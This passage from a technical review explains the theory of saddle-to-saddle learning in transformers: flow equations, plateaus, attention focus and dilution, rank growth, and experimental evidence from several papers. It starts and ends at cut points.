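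dW₀/dt = −G_M·W₁ᵀ − G_Φ·W₀W_KW_Qᵀ − G_Φᵀ·W₀W_QW_Kᵀ

dW₁/dt = −W₀ᵀ·G_M

dW_Q/dt = −W₀ᵀ·G_Φ·W₀W_K

dW_K/dt = −W₀ᵀ·G_Φᵀ·W₀W_Q

The embeddings have three terms because they affect the prediction in three ways: through the average that attention takes of them, through the queries, and through the keys. The query weights change in proportion to the key weights, and vice versa, so if both are zero they stay zero.

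### Leaving the origin

When all the weights are zero, attention is a plain average and every token has probability 1/d. Averaged over the last token, the correct probabilities are just π, so

G_M = −π(π − 1/d)ᵀ

where π − 1/d means π with 1/d subtracted from every entry. G_Φ is zero because it contains M. Even if it were not, the query and key equations would have no linear term, because they also contain W₀ twice. To first order, only the embeddings and output weights move.

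They behave like the two-layer linear networks described earlier, with a correlation matrix −G_M that has only one non-zero singular value. Let ‖π‖ be the length of π, let q be π scaled to length one, and let u be π − 1/d scaled to length one. The vectors g = W₀ᵀq and h = W₁u have one entry per hidden dimension and obey

dg/dt = μh, dh/dt = μg, where μ = ‖π‖·‖π − 1/d‖

In the example μ is 0.663 × 0.327, or 0.217. The sum g + h grows at this rate, the difference g − h decays at the same rate, and the rest of W₀ and W₁ stays where it started. The two matrices therefore approach the form

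W₀ = κqαᵀ, W₁ = καuᵀ

where κ is their common size and α is a vector of length one in the direction of the initial g + h.

In the example, A's embedding is three times as long as each of the other two, and the output weights raise the logit of A and lower those of B and C by half as much. The data determine this pattern, but α depends on the random initial weights. With two hidden dimensions, for example, g = (0.01, 0) and h = (0, 0.01) give α = (0.71, 0.71). No direction in hidden space fits the data better than any other, because rotating all the embeddings and adjusting the other matrices to match leaves M and Φ unchanged.

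Whether the embeddings share one direction also depends on the data. Most tokens in a long Markov sequence are far from its end, so the token that follows the sequence has distribution π regardless of the value of any one of them. Training therefore first pushes every embedding in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the token's frequency. In other tasks, this initial direction differs between tokens. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) trained networks from small weights on tasks such as addition, where each number in the input changes the distribution of the answer. The number embeddings first formed a smooth ordered structure that reflected these distributions. A separation between odd and even numbers, which depends on the other numbers in the input, appeared later.

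The linear equations stop being accurate once κ is no longer small. As long as the other components and the attention scores remain negligible, κ follows

dκ/dt = ‖π‖·√(d/(d − 1))·κ·(π₁ − p₁)

where π₁ is the frequency of A and p₁ is the probability the model gives it:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + (d − 1)·exp(−bκ²)), where b = ‖π‖(π₁ − π₂) / ‖π − 1/d‖

Chen and colleagues prove that training follows this equation up to an error that vanishes as the starting weights shrink. In the example b is 0.812. If g and h both start as the same vector of length 0.01, the solution is:

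| Time | κ | Probability of A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.333 | 1.099 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.335 | 1.097 |
| 15 | 0.252 | 0.345 | 1.085 |
| 20 | 0.643 | 0.412 | 1.022 |
| 25 | 1.039 | 0.546 | 0.956 |
| 30 | 1.146 | 0.593 | 0.950 |

Growth stops when the probability of A reaches its frequency.

### The earlier two-stage result

Chen and Luo proposed in an October 2025 paper that the other weights settle before the queries and keys start to move. Their one-layer transformer sorts sequences into two classes. It has a value matrix W_V inside attention, followed by a feed-forward network with two more weight matrices.

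Near the origin, the output is approximately a product of these three matrices, so the origin is degenerate, as in the three-weight network of the previous section. Let E be this product applied to v, the direction of the sum of all input vectors, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. After a rescaling of time, Chen and Luo show that

dE/dt ≥ 3E^(4/3)

The two sides are equal for three equal single weights. If E is positive, this inequality implies that E becomes infinite in finite time, which corresponds to an escape time of order 1/ε. They prove that a random start almost surely leads to this blow-up in the approximate equations, even if E starts negative.

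The result that W_V condenses also depends on the assumption that certain products of the weights are positive. In the synthetic experiment, nearly all of these products were positive within 200 training steps.

For the second stage, they assume that the three outer matrices have nearly stopped changing while the query and key weights are still small. To leading order,

dW_Q/dt = FW_K, dW_K/dt = FᵀW_Q

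where F depends on the data and the outer matrices. Each non-zero singular value of F gives combinations of W_Q and W_K that grow at that rate and others that decay at it. If the largest singular value is unique, the growing combinations that belong to it dominate, and both matrices approach rank one after rescaling to a fixed size.

The synthetic task was to find a marker among ten tokens and output the token after it, shifted by zero or one depending on the marker. The starting weights had a standard deviation of about 0.004, a tenth of the usual scale for a model of that width. The value and feed-forward matrices condensed first, and the loss then reached a long plateau. During the plateau, the effective rank of the query and key matrices dropped sharply. Chen and Luo kept the embeddings and the output layer fixed, so this experiment does not test whether embeddings condense. A two-layer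 transformer with residual connections, trained on Wikipedia text, went through the two stages in the same order.

Chen and colleagues present their theorem about the first stage as a rephrasing of this earlier one, but their model has two outer matrices instead of three. As a result, escape takes time of order ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, and condensation does not require the extra assumption. Chen and colleagues can also calculate the critical point that Chen and Luo had to assume for the second stage.

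### The unigram saddle

Setting p₁ equal to π₁ in the equation for κ gives the size of the outer weights at the second critical point:

κ₁² = (1/b)·ln[(d − 1)π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

In the example, this is ln 3 / 0.812 = 1.35, so κ₁ = 1.16. The query and key weights are zero, and the model predicts π whatever the last token is.

This is still a poor prediction for each particular token. When the last token is i, the error is

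Pᵢ − π = λ(eᵢ − π)

so the model always underestimates the chance of a repeat. But these errors cancel when averaged over the last token. Because attention is a plain average, the outer weights receive only this average error, which makes G_M zero. All four flow equations then give zero.

Varre and colleagues prove a more general condition for this kind of cancellation. The gradient of the loss is zero if the model predicts the correct probabilities given only the last few tokens, and the gradients of its log-probabilities depend only on those tokens and on the process that generated the sequence. The unigram saddle satisfies this condition with zero tokens. In their two-layer transformer, where every training sequence comes from a different random process, predictors that use too few tokens meet the condition only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. These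 predictors are therefore near-critical points, while the unigram saddle in the one-layer model is an exact critical point at finite weights, though it also requires an infinitely long context. The condition does not determine whether the point has an unstable direction or whether training comes near it.

The formula for κ₁ requires the rare tokens to be equally frequent. Along the condensed directions, W₀ and W₁ produce logits whose differences are proportional to the differences in token frequency, but a unigram predictor's logits must differ by the differences in log frequency. If there are only two distinct frequencies, there is one difference to match, and κ can be chosen to match it. Frequencies of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 give two differences, and no single κ matches both. A unigram critical point still exists, but the output weights have to change direction, towards the vector of log frequencies,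 to reach it.

Under plain averaging, the model can only output one probability distribution, which has d − 1 free values. To second order, the loss therefore depends on only d − 1 combinations of the outer weights. If the model in the example has 100 hidden dimensions, it has 600 outer weights. Displacements in two directions shrink, at rates of 0.428 and 0.119, and the other 598 directions have zero eigenvalues. These include every displacement that would add a second embedding direction. A new direction neither grows nor shrinks because the average error is zero, whereas at a saddle of the linear networks in the earlier sections, the remaining error makes a new direction grow.

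This neutrality depends on the context being long. In a context of s tokens, a plain average gives the last token a weight of 1/s. The chain tends to repeat tokens, so the ones just before the last are often the same as it. The average therefore carries a weak signal about the next token, with a strength of about λ/((1 − λ)s), or 4/s in the example. The largest eigenvalue of V(π) is 0.36, so a second embedding direction can grow at a rate of about 1.44/s. For 1,000 tokens this is about 0.0014, too slow to matter before attention starts to change. For contexts much shorter than about 64 tokens, the second direction would grow faster than the query and key weights.

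### How the query and key weights grow

Attention can use the errors that cancel for the outer weights, because its scores depend on the last token. At the unigram saddle,

G_Φ = −λκ₁²·V(π)u·qᵀV(π)

Substituting this and W₀ = κ₁qαᵀ into the flow equations gives

dW_Q/dt = c·ααᵀW_K, dW_K/dt = c·ααᵀW_Q

with the growth rate

c = λκ₁⁴σ⁴ / (‖π − 1/d‖·‖π‖³), where σ² = Σπᵢ³ − (Σπᵢ²)²

This is the earlier result of Chen and Luo with an explicit F of rank one. The quantity σ² is the variance of a token's own frequency when we pick a token at random from the text. In the example that frequency is 0.6 with probability 0.6 and 0.2 with probability 0.4, so σ² = 0.0384. The growth rate is then

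c = 0.8 × 1.83 × 0.00147 / (0.327 × 0.292) ≈ 0.023

The factor λ is there because without repeats the last token says nothing about the next one, and attention cannot improve the prediction.

The growth depends only on the vectors W_Qᵀα and W_Kᵀα. Their sum grows at the rate c and their difference decays at the same rate. Chen and colleagues describe the matrix of this linear system as positive semidefinite, which would rule out decay, but their equations give it the eigenvalues c, −c and 0. With 100 hidden dimensions, 100 directions grow, 100 decay and 19,800 are neutral. The unstable direction is therefore not unique, and the random start selects one combination of the growing directions, as it does at the origin. The conclusion that the query and key weights grow together still holds.

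They approach the form

W_Q = W_K = τ·αβᵀ

where τ is their size and β is a vector of length one in the direction of the initial sum. This takes some time to become visible. The neutral part of each matrix stays at its random starting value, and with 100 hidden dimensions it is initially about 14 times as large as the growing part. At c = 0.023, the growing part needs about 117 units of time to catch up.

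The weights grow by a factor of e in 4.6 units of time at the origin and in 44 at the unigram saddle, so the second escape is about ten times slower. Growth from 0.01 to 1 would take 21 units at the first rate and 203 at the second. The query and key weights grow little along the path from the origin. According to the same equations, their growing combination increases by only about a fifth in the first 30 units of time, because its growth rate contains κ⁴ and κ is small for most of that time.

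Both rates depend strongly on how unequal the token frequencies are. With λ = 0.8 they are:

| Frequencies of A, B and C | Rate at the origin | Rate at the unigram saddle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.464 | 0.070 | 7 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.217 | 0.023 | 10 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 1,000 |

While all the embeddings lie along α, attention can distinguish tokens only by their distance along it, which is proportional to their frequency. If the frequencies are similar, the query and key weights have hardly any difference to amplify.

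The proof that training reaches this saddle shows that the weights come within a small fixed distance of it. The theorem about what happens next assumes a distance of order ε, as is natural for an argument based on Lemma 3.1. This small gap is harmless in the example. The outer weights approach the saddle at a rate of 0.428, so the distance shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 in 5.4 units of time, while the query and key weights grow by only about 13%.

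### Attention turns to the frequent token

Once the query and key weights have aligned, the attention scores are

Φᵢⱼ = κ₁²τ²·πᵢπⱼ / ‖π‖²

Every token therefore gives its highest score to the most frequent token, and the preference is strongest when the last token is itself frequent. This is the focus stage. Chen and colleagues show that as τ tends to infinity, all attention goes to A, regardless of which token came last.

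That limit describes the direction in which attention moves, not where training ends up, because the linear equations hold only while τ is small. To see how far the focus is useful, we can keep the outer weights fixed at the saddle and increase τ:

| τ | Attention to A after A | Attention to A after B or C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.933 |
| 1.6 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.925 |
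| 2 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.930 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.954 |
| infinite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.969 |

The loss falls at first because attention now depends on the last token. When that token is A, the averaged vector is longer, and the model gives A a higher probability. At τ = 1.6 this probability is 0.67 after A and 0.63 after B or C. The true probabilities are 0.92 and 0.12, so the prediction has improved after A and worsened after B or C. If τ grows further, the difference between the two cases disappears again, because the model attends almost entirely to A in both. With fixed outer weights, gradient flow would stop near τ = 1.6, at a loss of 0.925.

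The focus on A can therefore account for only a small part of the drop from 0.950 to the bigram loss of 0.412. The rest requires the embeddings and output weights to change as well. When they do, the rare tokens attend less to A, a stage that Chen and colleagues call dilution.

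## Saddle-to-saddle learning proved for other transformer tasks

In the one-layer transformer of Chen and colleagues, leaving the origin gives the embeddings a shared direction, and leaving the unigram saddle lets attention depend on the last token. In transformers trained on other tasks, leaving a saddle can raise the rank of a weight matrix or add an active attention head, a token of context or an attended position. Nobody has proved that an unrestricted transformer learns through a sequence of such steps. Each proof relies on a simplification, which also limits what the model can add in one step.

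### Diagonal attention weights

An early proof comes from Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*. They make every attention matrix diagonal and train only the attention weights. Each head then has four lists of weights, for its keys, queries, values and output. The transformer's output depends on these lists only through two entrywise products, key times query and value times output. Each entry of a product is therefore a pair of weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, which behaves like the two-weight network solved earlier:

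duᵢ/dt = gᵢvᵢ, dvᵢ/dt = gᵢuᵢ

Here gᵢ is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to uᵢvᵢ. The softmax, the feed-forward layers and the data all affect the pair through gᵢ. Near a saddle, gᵢ is almost constant, so the pair grows exponentially at rate |gᵢ|. If all the weights start at size α, the pair with the largest |gᵢ| reaches order one in time about ln(1/α)/|gᵢ|.

The theorem covers all later stages of training. As α tends to zero, with time measured in units of ln(1/α), the weights stay at one saddle and then jump to the next, with at most one new pair becoming non-zero each time. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its non-zero entries, so each jump raises the rank of one head's key–query or value–output product by at most one. As in the diagonal linear networks of Pesme and Flammarion, growth during earlier plateaus carries over to later ones.

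The equations also imply that the first pair to grow must be a value–output pair. At the origin the value–output product is zero, so a head contributes nothing, whichever tokens it attends to, and gᵢ is therefore zero for every key–query pair. In Chen and Luo's model, too, the query and key weights grow only after the others.

The theorem assumes that no two pairs reach order one at the same rescaled time. This assumption fails at the first saddle if a layer has several heads, because all heads average the tokens in the same way at the origin. Corresponding value–output pairs in different heads therefore have the same gᵢ and grow together. Boix-Adserà and colleagues state their result for any number of heads, but the assumption can hold from the start only with one head per layer. They tested the theorem with a single diagonal head trained to imitate another. The stages were already visible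 at α = 0.01, and the loss curves approached a staircase as α shrank. When the researchers pushed the weights slightly off a plateau, the weights returned to it.

With diagonal matrices, the possible new directions are just the coordinate axes, so the theorem predicts when a direction starts to grow but not how training finds it, as it must in a real transformer. To see whether something similar happens with full matrices, Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained vision transformers on the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They used the standard starting scale and Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. At that scale the matrices are far from low-rank at the start, so they measured the stable rank of the change in each product since the start of training. It rose gradually and stayed low compared with the stable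 rank of the initial product. In a vision transformer with six layers of eight heads, smaller starting weights led to changes of lower stable rank.

These experiments are better evidence for the "gradual rank increase" in the title than for training passing near saddles. Stable rank could also rise steadily if many directions grew at different rates and training never came near a saddle.

### Merged and separate key and query weights

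*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the matrices full and removes the softmax instead. The task is the regression problem described earlier, with a new hidden weight vector for every sequence. The model sees N pairs of a vector x and its target y, and must predict y for a new vector x_q. The vectors have D components, and their covariance matrix Λ has eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D, in decreasing order. These are the variances of x along D perpendicular directions, the principal components.

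Many theoretical papers merge the key and query matrices of a head into a single matrix U. Let β be the average of y·x over the examples in the sequence. With merged matrices, the model predicts

Σ vᵢ·βᵀUᵢx_q

where the sum runs over heads and vᵢ is a single value weight. With separate key and query weights of rank one, a product of two vectors replaces Uᵢ:

Σ vᵢ·βᵀkᵢqᵢᵀx_q

If there are at least D heads, both versions can express the same predictors, and both end at the same loss, though they reach it in different ways.

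The merged version multiplies two sets of weights, so it is a two-layer linear network with one output. Its inputs are the D² products of a component of β and a component of x_q. Such a network has a plateau only at the origin. Once vᵢ has grown, every entry of Uᵢ receives a slope proportional to vᵢ, even if the entry is still close to zero, so small entries do not hold back any part of the solution.

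The separate version multiplies three sets of weights. In a head that is still near zero, the slope for kᵢ is proportional to vᵢ times qᵢ, both of which are tiny. A single head also contributes only a matrix of rank one, which is enough for one principal component. Zhang, Singh and colleagues prove that gradient flow can stop at 2^D different predictors, one for each subset of the components. From small weights, training visits D + 1 of them, adding the components in order of variance. While a head learns component m, its value weight at first obeys

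dv/dt = λₘ²v²

so the wait is about 1/(λₘ²v₀), where v₀ is the head's value weight at the beginning of the plateau. In their main experiment the inputs had four components with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each sequence had 31 examples. The theory then gives the following values, if every wait begins with a head of size 0.01:

| Components learned | Loss on the plateau | Wait for the next component |
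|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 625 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1,111 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.14 | none |

The simulated losses levelled off at the calculated values. The later waits are shorter than in the table if the remaining heads have grown in the meantime. Because these waits depend on how much each head has grown, the timing of the later drops varied more from run to run. For comparison, the merged version leaves the origin after ln(1/ε)/√(Σλ⁴), or about 24 units of time with ε = 0.01.

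On each plateau, the model performs principal component regression, fitting the examples using only the components it has learned.

The flow equations also show why a head that has learned one component does not go on to learn the next. Suppose a head has learned a component with variance λ, and its key and query vectors have small parts along an unlearned component with variance λ′. In a long context, these parts decay if λ is larger than λ′. If λ is smaller, one combination of them grows exponentially, by a factor of e in about 32 units of time when λ = 0.3 and λ′ = 0.4. A head that has learned a weaker component therefore soon turns towards a stronger one, but a head that has learned the strongest component stays there, so a new head has to learn the next component.

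Heads in real transformers have key and query matrices of rank greater than one. In this model, a head of rank R has R pairs of key and query vectors that share one value weight. With eight components to learn, rank-one heads produced eight plateaus. Rank-two heads produced clear plateaus only after the model had learned 0, 2, 4 and 6 components, and rank-four heads only after 0 and 4. Once the first pair in a head has grown, the shared value weight has grown too, so the remaining pairs can grow exponentially.

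The proof covers the stopping points. The account of the path between them assumes that each grown head's weights lie along one component and that all but one of the other heads stay near zero. Simulations agree closely with this account. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues restored the softmax, the loss again dropped once with merged weights and several times with separate ones, but no theorem covers that case.

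The staircase also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) applies the same equations to an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each weight update roughly equal. In this version, all the heads learn at the same time.

### Longer contexts and the induction head

Varre and colleagues keep the softmax and study a task in which the model has to count. A new random process generates each training sequence, so the model cannot store the token probabilities in its weights and has to estimate them from the sequence itself. In the sequence A B C C B A A B, the last token, B, appears twice earlier, followed once by C and once by A, so a bigram counter gives each a probability of ½. A trigram counter uses the last two tokens, A B, which appear together only once earlier, followed by C, so it predicts C.

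A two-layer transformer can do this by using one first-layer head to copy the previous token into each position. A second-layer head, called an induction head, compares these copies with the current token and so attends to the positions just after earlier occurrences of that token. For a trigram counter, another first-layer head copies the token two places back, and the second layer attends to positions where both tokens match. Varre and colleagues obtain the counters for shorter contexts by switching off the first-layer heads that copy more distant tokens.

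They prove that at each of these shorter-context solutions the length of the gradient is at most of order

√c·E + T√c·exp(−c)

where T is the length of the sequence, c is the scale of the attention weights and E is the mean squared error of the counts. The second term is there because softmax never gives a token exactly zero attention. The first term reflects the small number of cases in a finite sequence. In their experiment the sequences had 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five, so the current token has typically occurred about six times. A probability of 0.2 estimated from six cases has a standard error of 0.16.

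Varre and colleagues state that the first term falls exponentially with T, but the mean squared error of a frequency falls only as 1/T. Their conclusion still holds. If c grows as 2·ln T, for example, both terms are of order √(ln T)/T and tend to zero.

The solutions are therefore only near-critical for any finite sequence length. At a near-critical point, a small gradient g keeps pushing the weights, as the constant h did in the imperfect pitchfork. If this push has a component along an unstable direction with growth rate μ, the plateau lasts at most roughly (1/μ)·ln(μ/g), however close training comes to the point. The theorem bounds g but does not give μ, so it explains why training slows down at these solutions but does not predict for how long.

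Varre and colleagues trained a transformer with two first-layer heads on trigram data, using Adam. At first both heads spread their attention evenly over the preceding tokens. On the bigram plateau both attended to the previous token. An induction head needs only one such head, so the second was redundant. The loss fell again when one of the two switched to attending to the token two places back.

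The previous token probably came first because of the architecture. To match the most recent token, the second layer needs only one copied token, because the skip connection supplies the current token directly. To match only the token before it, the second layer needs copies at both the current and the earlier position. The data don't account for the order, because the transition probabilities are random and the two preceding tokens are equally informative on average.

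### Heads that share a position and then separate

In the trigram experiment, two heads performed the same function until one of them switched to another. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, study this behaviour in a task that needs only one attention layer. The next token depends on the previous twelve, divided into three groups of four. The model must average the tokens in each group and multiply each average by a different matrix to get that group's contribution to the logits. The matrices differ in magnitude, so some groups affect the prediction more than others. The natural solution uses one head per group.

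At first, all three heads attended to the most important group. One head then moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive and the later one cooperative. They also trained models given only the last four or eight tokens. During training, the full model's predictions came close to those of the four-token model, then to those of the eight-token model, before it learned to use all twelve tokens.

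Attention heads that start identical stay identical, as identical hidden units do, so three of them can compute only what one could. When Yüksel and colleagues started all the attention and value weights at zero, the model learned only one of the three patterns. When the attention weights started at small random values, it learned all three, but smaller values made learning slower.

The proofs use regression on independent random vectors, one per position, instead of the token prediction task. The target is the sum of the vectors at h positions, each multiplied by its own matrix. These matrices are mutually orthogonal and have sizes m₁ > m₂ > … > mₕ. The model has h heads, each with a value matrix and a list of attention weights over the positions.

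Yüksel and colleagues prove that if all the heads start identical and no other position starts with an advantage over the most important one, every head ends up attending only to that position, with a value matrix equal to 1/h of the target matrix. If the heads instead start within a small distance ε of each other, they stay within ε·exp(Ct) of the identical-head solution, for some constant C, until time ln(1/ε)/(2C), when the distance is at most √ε. Nearly symmetric starting weights therefore keep the heads nearly identical for a long time, and the remaining differences determine which head departs from the shared solution.

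At the end of the shared phase, the softmax holds the heads in place. The slope for each attention score contains a product of attention weights, so it vanishes when one position has all the attention. A head can leave only if it still gives some attention η to the second position. Let y be the component of its value matrix along the second target matrix, scaled to length one. If the other heads adjust quickly and η is small, then

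dy/dt ≈ m₂η, dη/dt ≈ 2m₂yη²

With y = 0 and η = η₀ at the start, these give η = η₀·exp(y²), and the escape takes about 0.89/(m₂η₀). For m₂ = 1, this is 89 when η₀ = 0.01 and 890 when η₀ = 0.001. The wait grows as 1/η₀, as at the degenerate critical points described earlier, rather than as ln(1/η₀).

Yüksel and colleagues prove that the departing head ends up attending only to the second position, with the correct matrix. The proof uses the approximation that the other heads adjust quickly, and it needs a start from which the loss is already slightly lower than at the saddle. If only the first two positions receive attention, this condition is

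m₂y > ½|V|²η

where |V| is the size of the departing head's value matrix. With m₁ = 2, m₂ = 1 and three heads, |V| is about 0.67, and η = 0.001 requires y to be above 0.0002. The perturbation can be very small, but it must point towards the second position. The head must also give a tiny amount of attention to some third position. Otherwise it can come to rest with its attention split between the first two, where the loss is the same because the other heads compensate.

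The proof also assumes that the departing head does not return to the first position, and it does not show that the shared phase leaves behind the required kind of perturbation. The theorems therefore prove separate parts of the sequence, and only simulations connect them.

While the departing head still attends mostly to the first position, its new value matrix adds a wrong term to the prediction. The theory predicts that the other heads learn the opposite term to cancel it. Yüksel and colleagues found this cancellation in the simulated equations and in a small transformer trained on the original task, which makes the theory more convincing than a matching number of stages would.

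They also varied the data. Training had three clear stages when each group's matrix was 1.5 times as large as the next, and less distinct stages when the ratio was 1.3. With equal matrices, the model learned one pattern first and then the other two together. Smaller training sets also reduced the number of stages, and with 600 sequences the model gave the third group little attention.

### What each escape adds

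| Work | Added at an escape | What determines the order | What the starting weights determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boix-Adserà and colleagues | At most one rank in one head | The data | Nothing, in the limit of small weights |
| Zhang, Singh and colleagues | One rank-one head, with one principal component | The data | Which head grows |
| Varre and colleagues | One more token of context | Probably the architecture | Which head moves |
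| Yüksel and colleagues | One attended position or group | The data | Which head leaves |

Swapping two heads in the same layer never changes the loss, so the data can't determine which of them grows or leaves the saddle. Under gradient flow, only the starting weights can break that symmetry. The asymmetries in the data, unequal variances or unequal matrices, determine what the model learns next.

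In the two studies of separate heads, the effect of merging the key and query matrices depended on how much of the solution one head can represent. Merging them removed all but one plateau for Zhang, Singh and colleagues, because a single merged head can represent the complete predictor in their regression task. Yüksel and colleagues also merged them but still saw every stage. In their task with three groups, each head has one attention pattern and one value matrix, so it can handle only one group correctly, and the model needs another head for the next.

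## What measurements of trained transformers show

Researchers cannot see a saddle point in a loss curve, so they look for its effects on the weights and on the curvature of the loss. The theory predicts several such effects, but each can also have other causes.

| Observation | Why a saddle escape would produce it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank changes in the weights | A few directions outgrow the rest | An error shared by all contexts, such as wrong overall token frequencies, gives a nearly rank-one gradient |
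| A negative Hessian eigenvalue that appears on a plateau and later disappears | The loss curves downwards along the unstable direction | Small negative eigenvalues can occur far from any critical point |
| Longer plateaus from smaller starting weights | Training starts closer to the saddle at the origin | Small weights need time to reach a useful size, even if there are no later saddles |
| Growth outside the directions already in use | The unstable direction is transverse | Many directions may grow gradually at once |

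A stronger test is to change something that should control the escape, such as an asymmetry in the data, and check whether the waiting time changes as predicted, but few experiments do this.

### The four stages of "Focus and Dilution"

Chen and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on 100,000 sequences of 20 tokens from a Markov chain with λ = 0.8. The four tokens had frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. The model had a width of 256, and its weights started with a standard deviation of 1/256, a sixteenth of the usual 1/√256. Training used Adam with a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, whereas the theory assumes gradient flow.

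Training went through four stages, in the order that Chen and colleagues had predicted. In the first, the rows of the embedding matrix and the output projection aligned, while the query and key weights kept their random structure. In the second, the query and key weights condensed too, and between steps 350 and 550 every token attended increasingly to the most frequent one. In the third, the most frequent token attended mainly to itself, while the other tokens attended to it less and their embeddings shrank along the direction they shared. In the fourth, the rare tokens' embeddings began to grow at right angles to the most frequent token's embedding. The cycle then repeated with the second most frequent token in place of the most frequent one.

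The fourth stage is direct evidence of growth off the old subspace, but it does not test the proposed cause. Chen and colleagues attribute the new direction to a small frequency difference δ between otherwise equal rare tokens, which in their theory makes it grow at a rate proportional to δ. In the experiment, the asymmetry is not small, because each token is about four times as frequent as the next. A direct test would repeat the run with frequencies such as 0.6, 0.2 + δ and 0.2 − δ for several values of δ. Halving δ should then roughly double the time the new direction takes to grow by a given factor.

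The appendix describes different frequencies, which halve from one token to the next. For four tokens this gives 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. Squaring these numbers and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.753, 0.188, 0.047 and 0.012, which round to the values in the main text, so the appendix may omit a square. In either version, the token frequencies differ widely.

The short context also departs from the theory. The model predicts the twentieth token from the previous 19, and the chain makes a fresh draw only once every five steps, so a context contains 4.6 independent draws on average. As explained earlier, a second embedding direction may grow before attention does when the context is this short.

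The comparison also covers only the order of events, not their size or timing. With the main text's frequencies, the uniform, unigram and bigram losses are about 1.39, 0.73 and 0.30. A stricter test would compare the loss at each plateau with these values, and how long each plateau lasts with the calculated growth rates.

Chen and colleagues then trained the same simplified model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple language. In one WikiText example, they followed the attention of the token "continue" in a six-token input. The attention spread out, focused on whitespace, spread out again and then settled on "continue" itself. The embedding of whitespace kept growing, while those of other tokens shrank for a time. TinyStories gave similar patterns. Sometimes even the most frequent tokens' embeddings shrank, which the researchers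 attribute to variation between batches. These results suggest that focus and dilution do not depend on artificial data. They are weak evidence about larger models, because the model still had only one layer and no residual connections or normalisation.

### The order in which embeddings pick up statistics

In the networks Yao and colleagues studied, embeddings first reflected simple statistics of the data and then statistics that involve more context, a progression they call the "Context Staircase". The simplest statistic is the distribution of answers given one input token. The next also conditions on one other token in the context, and so on.

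Small initialisation explains the order. In the gradient of an embedding, each additional context token adds at least one factor of the embeddings' size. If that size is 0.01, a statistic with one context token starts with about a hundredth of the influence of a statistic with none. This disadvantage disappears as the embeddings grow.

To test this account, Yao and colleagues removed the simplest signal. They gave a feed-forward network two numbers from 1 to 20, and it had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by M. If M divides 20, every remainder is equally likely whatever the first number is, so the simplest statistic is the same for every number. The network needed thousands of epochs (passes through the data) to reach 95% accuracy for M = 4, 5, 10 and 20, but typically only a few hundred for the other values tested.

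A modest asymmetry can make this difference. With M = 6, for example, two of the six remainders have probability 0.20 for any given first number, and the other four have 0.15. Which two depends on the first number, and that dependence is enough to start separating the embeddings.

This is one of the few experiments that change a symmetry in the data and observe the effect on the delay. The result resembles the behavior of the equation dx/dt = δx + x², in which a small linear term can shorten a long delay. The resemblance is only partial, because changing M also changes the number of possible answers, and a long delay does not by itself show that the weights are near a critical point.

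Another comparison suggests that condensation is part of the cause. On a version of the task where the simplest statistic was uninformative, trainable embeddings first came to point in almost the same direction. A network with fixed random embeddings learned faster early on, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, which makes the numbers distinguishable from the start.

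In another experiment, a network with the activation zᴷ learned to add L numbers, modulo the number of possible inputs, only when K was at least L. This matches the analysis of the gradient but is less informative about training dynamics, because a network with K less than L cannot represent the task at all. Its logits are sums of terms that each involve at most K of the numbers, and any K of the numbers give no information about the answer.

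Yao and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens. For the 200 most frequent tokens, they compared the similarities between embeddings with the similarities between next-token distributions. The correlation rose quickly from near zero, peaked early in training, and then fell to a lower, stable level. A statistic that includes one more context token continued to predict the embeddings' similarities well. This is the expected order, but a gradual process without saddle points could also produce it.

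### Attention as the bottleneck

The best causal evidence about what holds up learning during a plateau comes from Gopalani and Hu's interventions. Their main task was the addition of neighbouring numbers mentioned in the first section, with lists of 16 numbers and sums modulo 17. The first output was a copy of the first number. They used attention without softmax to rule out vanishing softmax gradients as the cause of the plateau.

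The model soon learned to copy the first number but got most of the others wrong. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs were identical to the output that came next. The hidden vectors also became nearly parallel. The partial solution differed between tasks. In multi-digit addition, for example, the model first learned the final carry.

Between steps 50 and 150, the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably while the loss hardly moved. Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention at the correct positions by 10 from the start of training, which shortened the plateau and reduced the peak cosine similarity from about 0.95 to 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. The plateau disappeared when they fixed the embeddings and attention weights at their final trained values and trained only the later layers. It remained when they fixed only the feed-forward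 layer or only the embeddings at their final values.

These experiments show that slow learning of attention prolongs the plateau. The results are consistent with escape from a saddle point but do not test that explanation, because learning attention faster would shorten the plateau whatever the cause of the slowness. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention takes so long to learn.

The repetitive outputs and parallel hidden vectors are also weaker evidence for a saddle than they might seem, because hidden vectors can collapse without a long plateau. When the task was to repeat the first number at every position, a single gradient step raised the average similarity between hidden vectors to about 0.5, and the loss had no noticeable plateau.

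### Curvature and starting scale in small models

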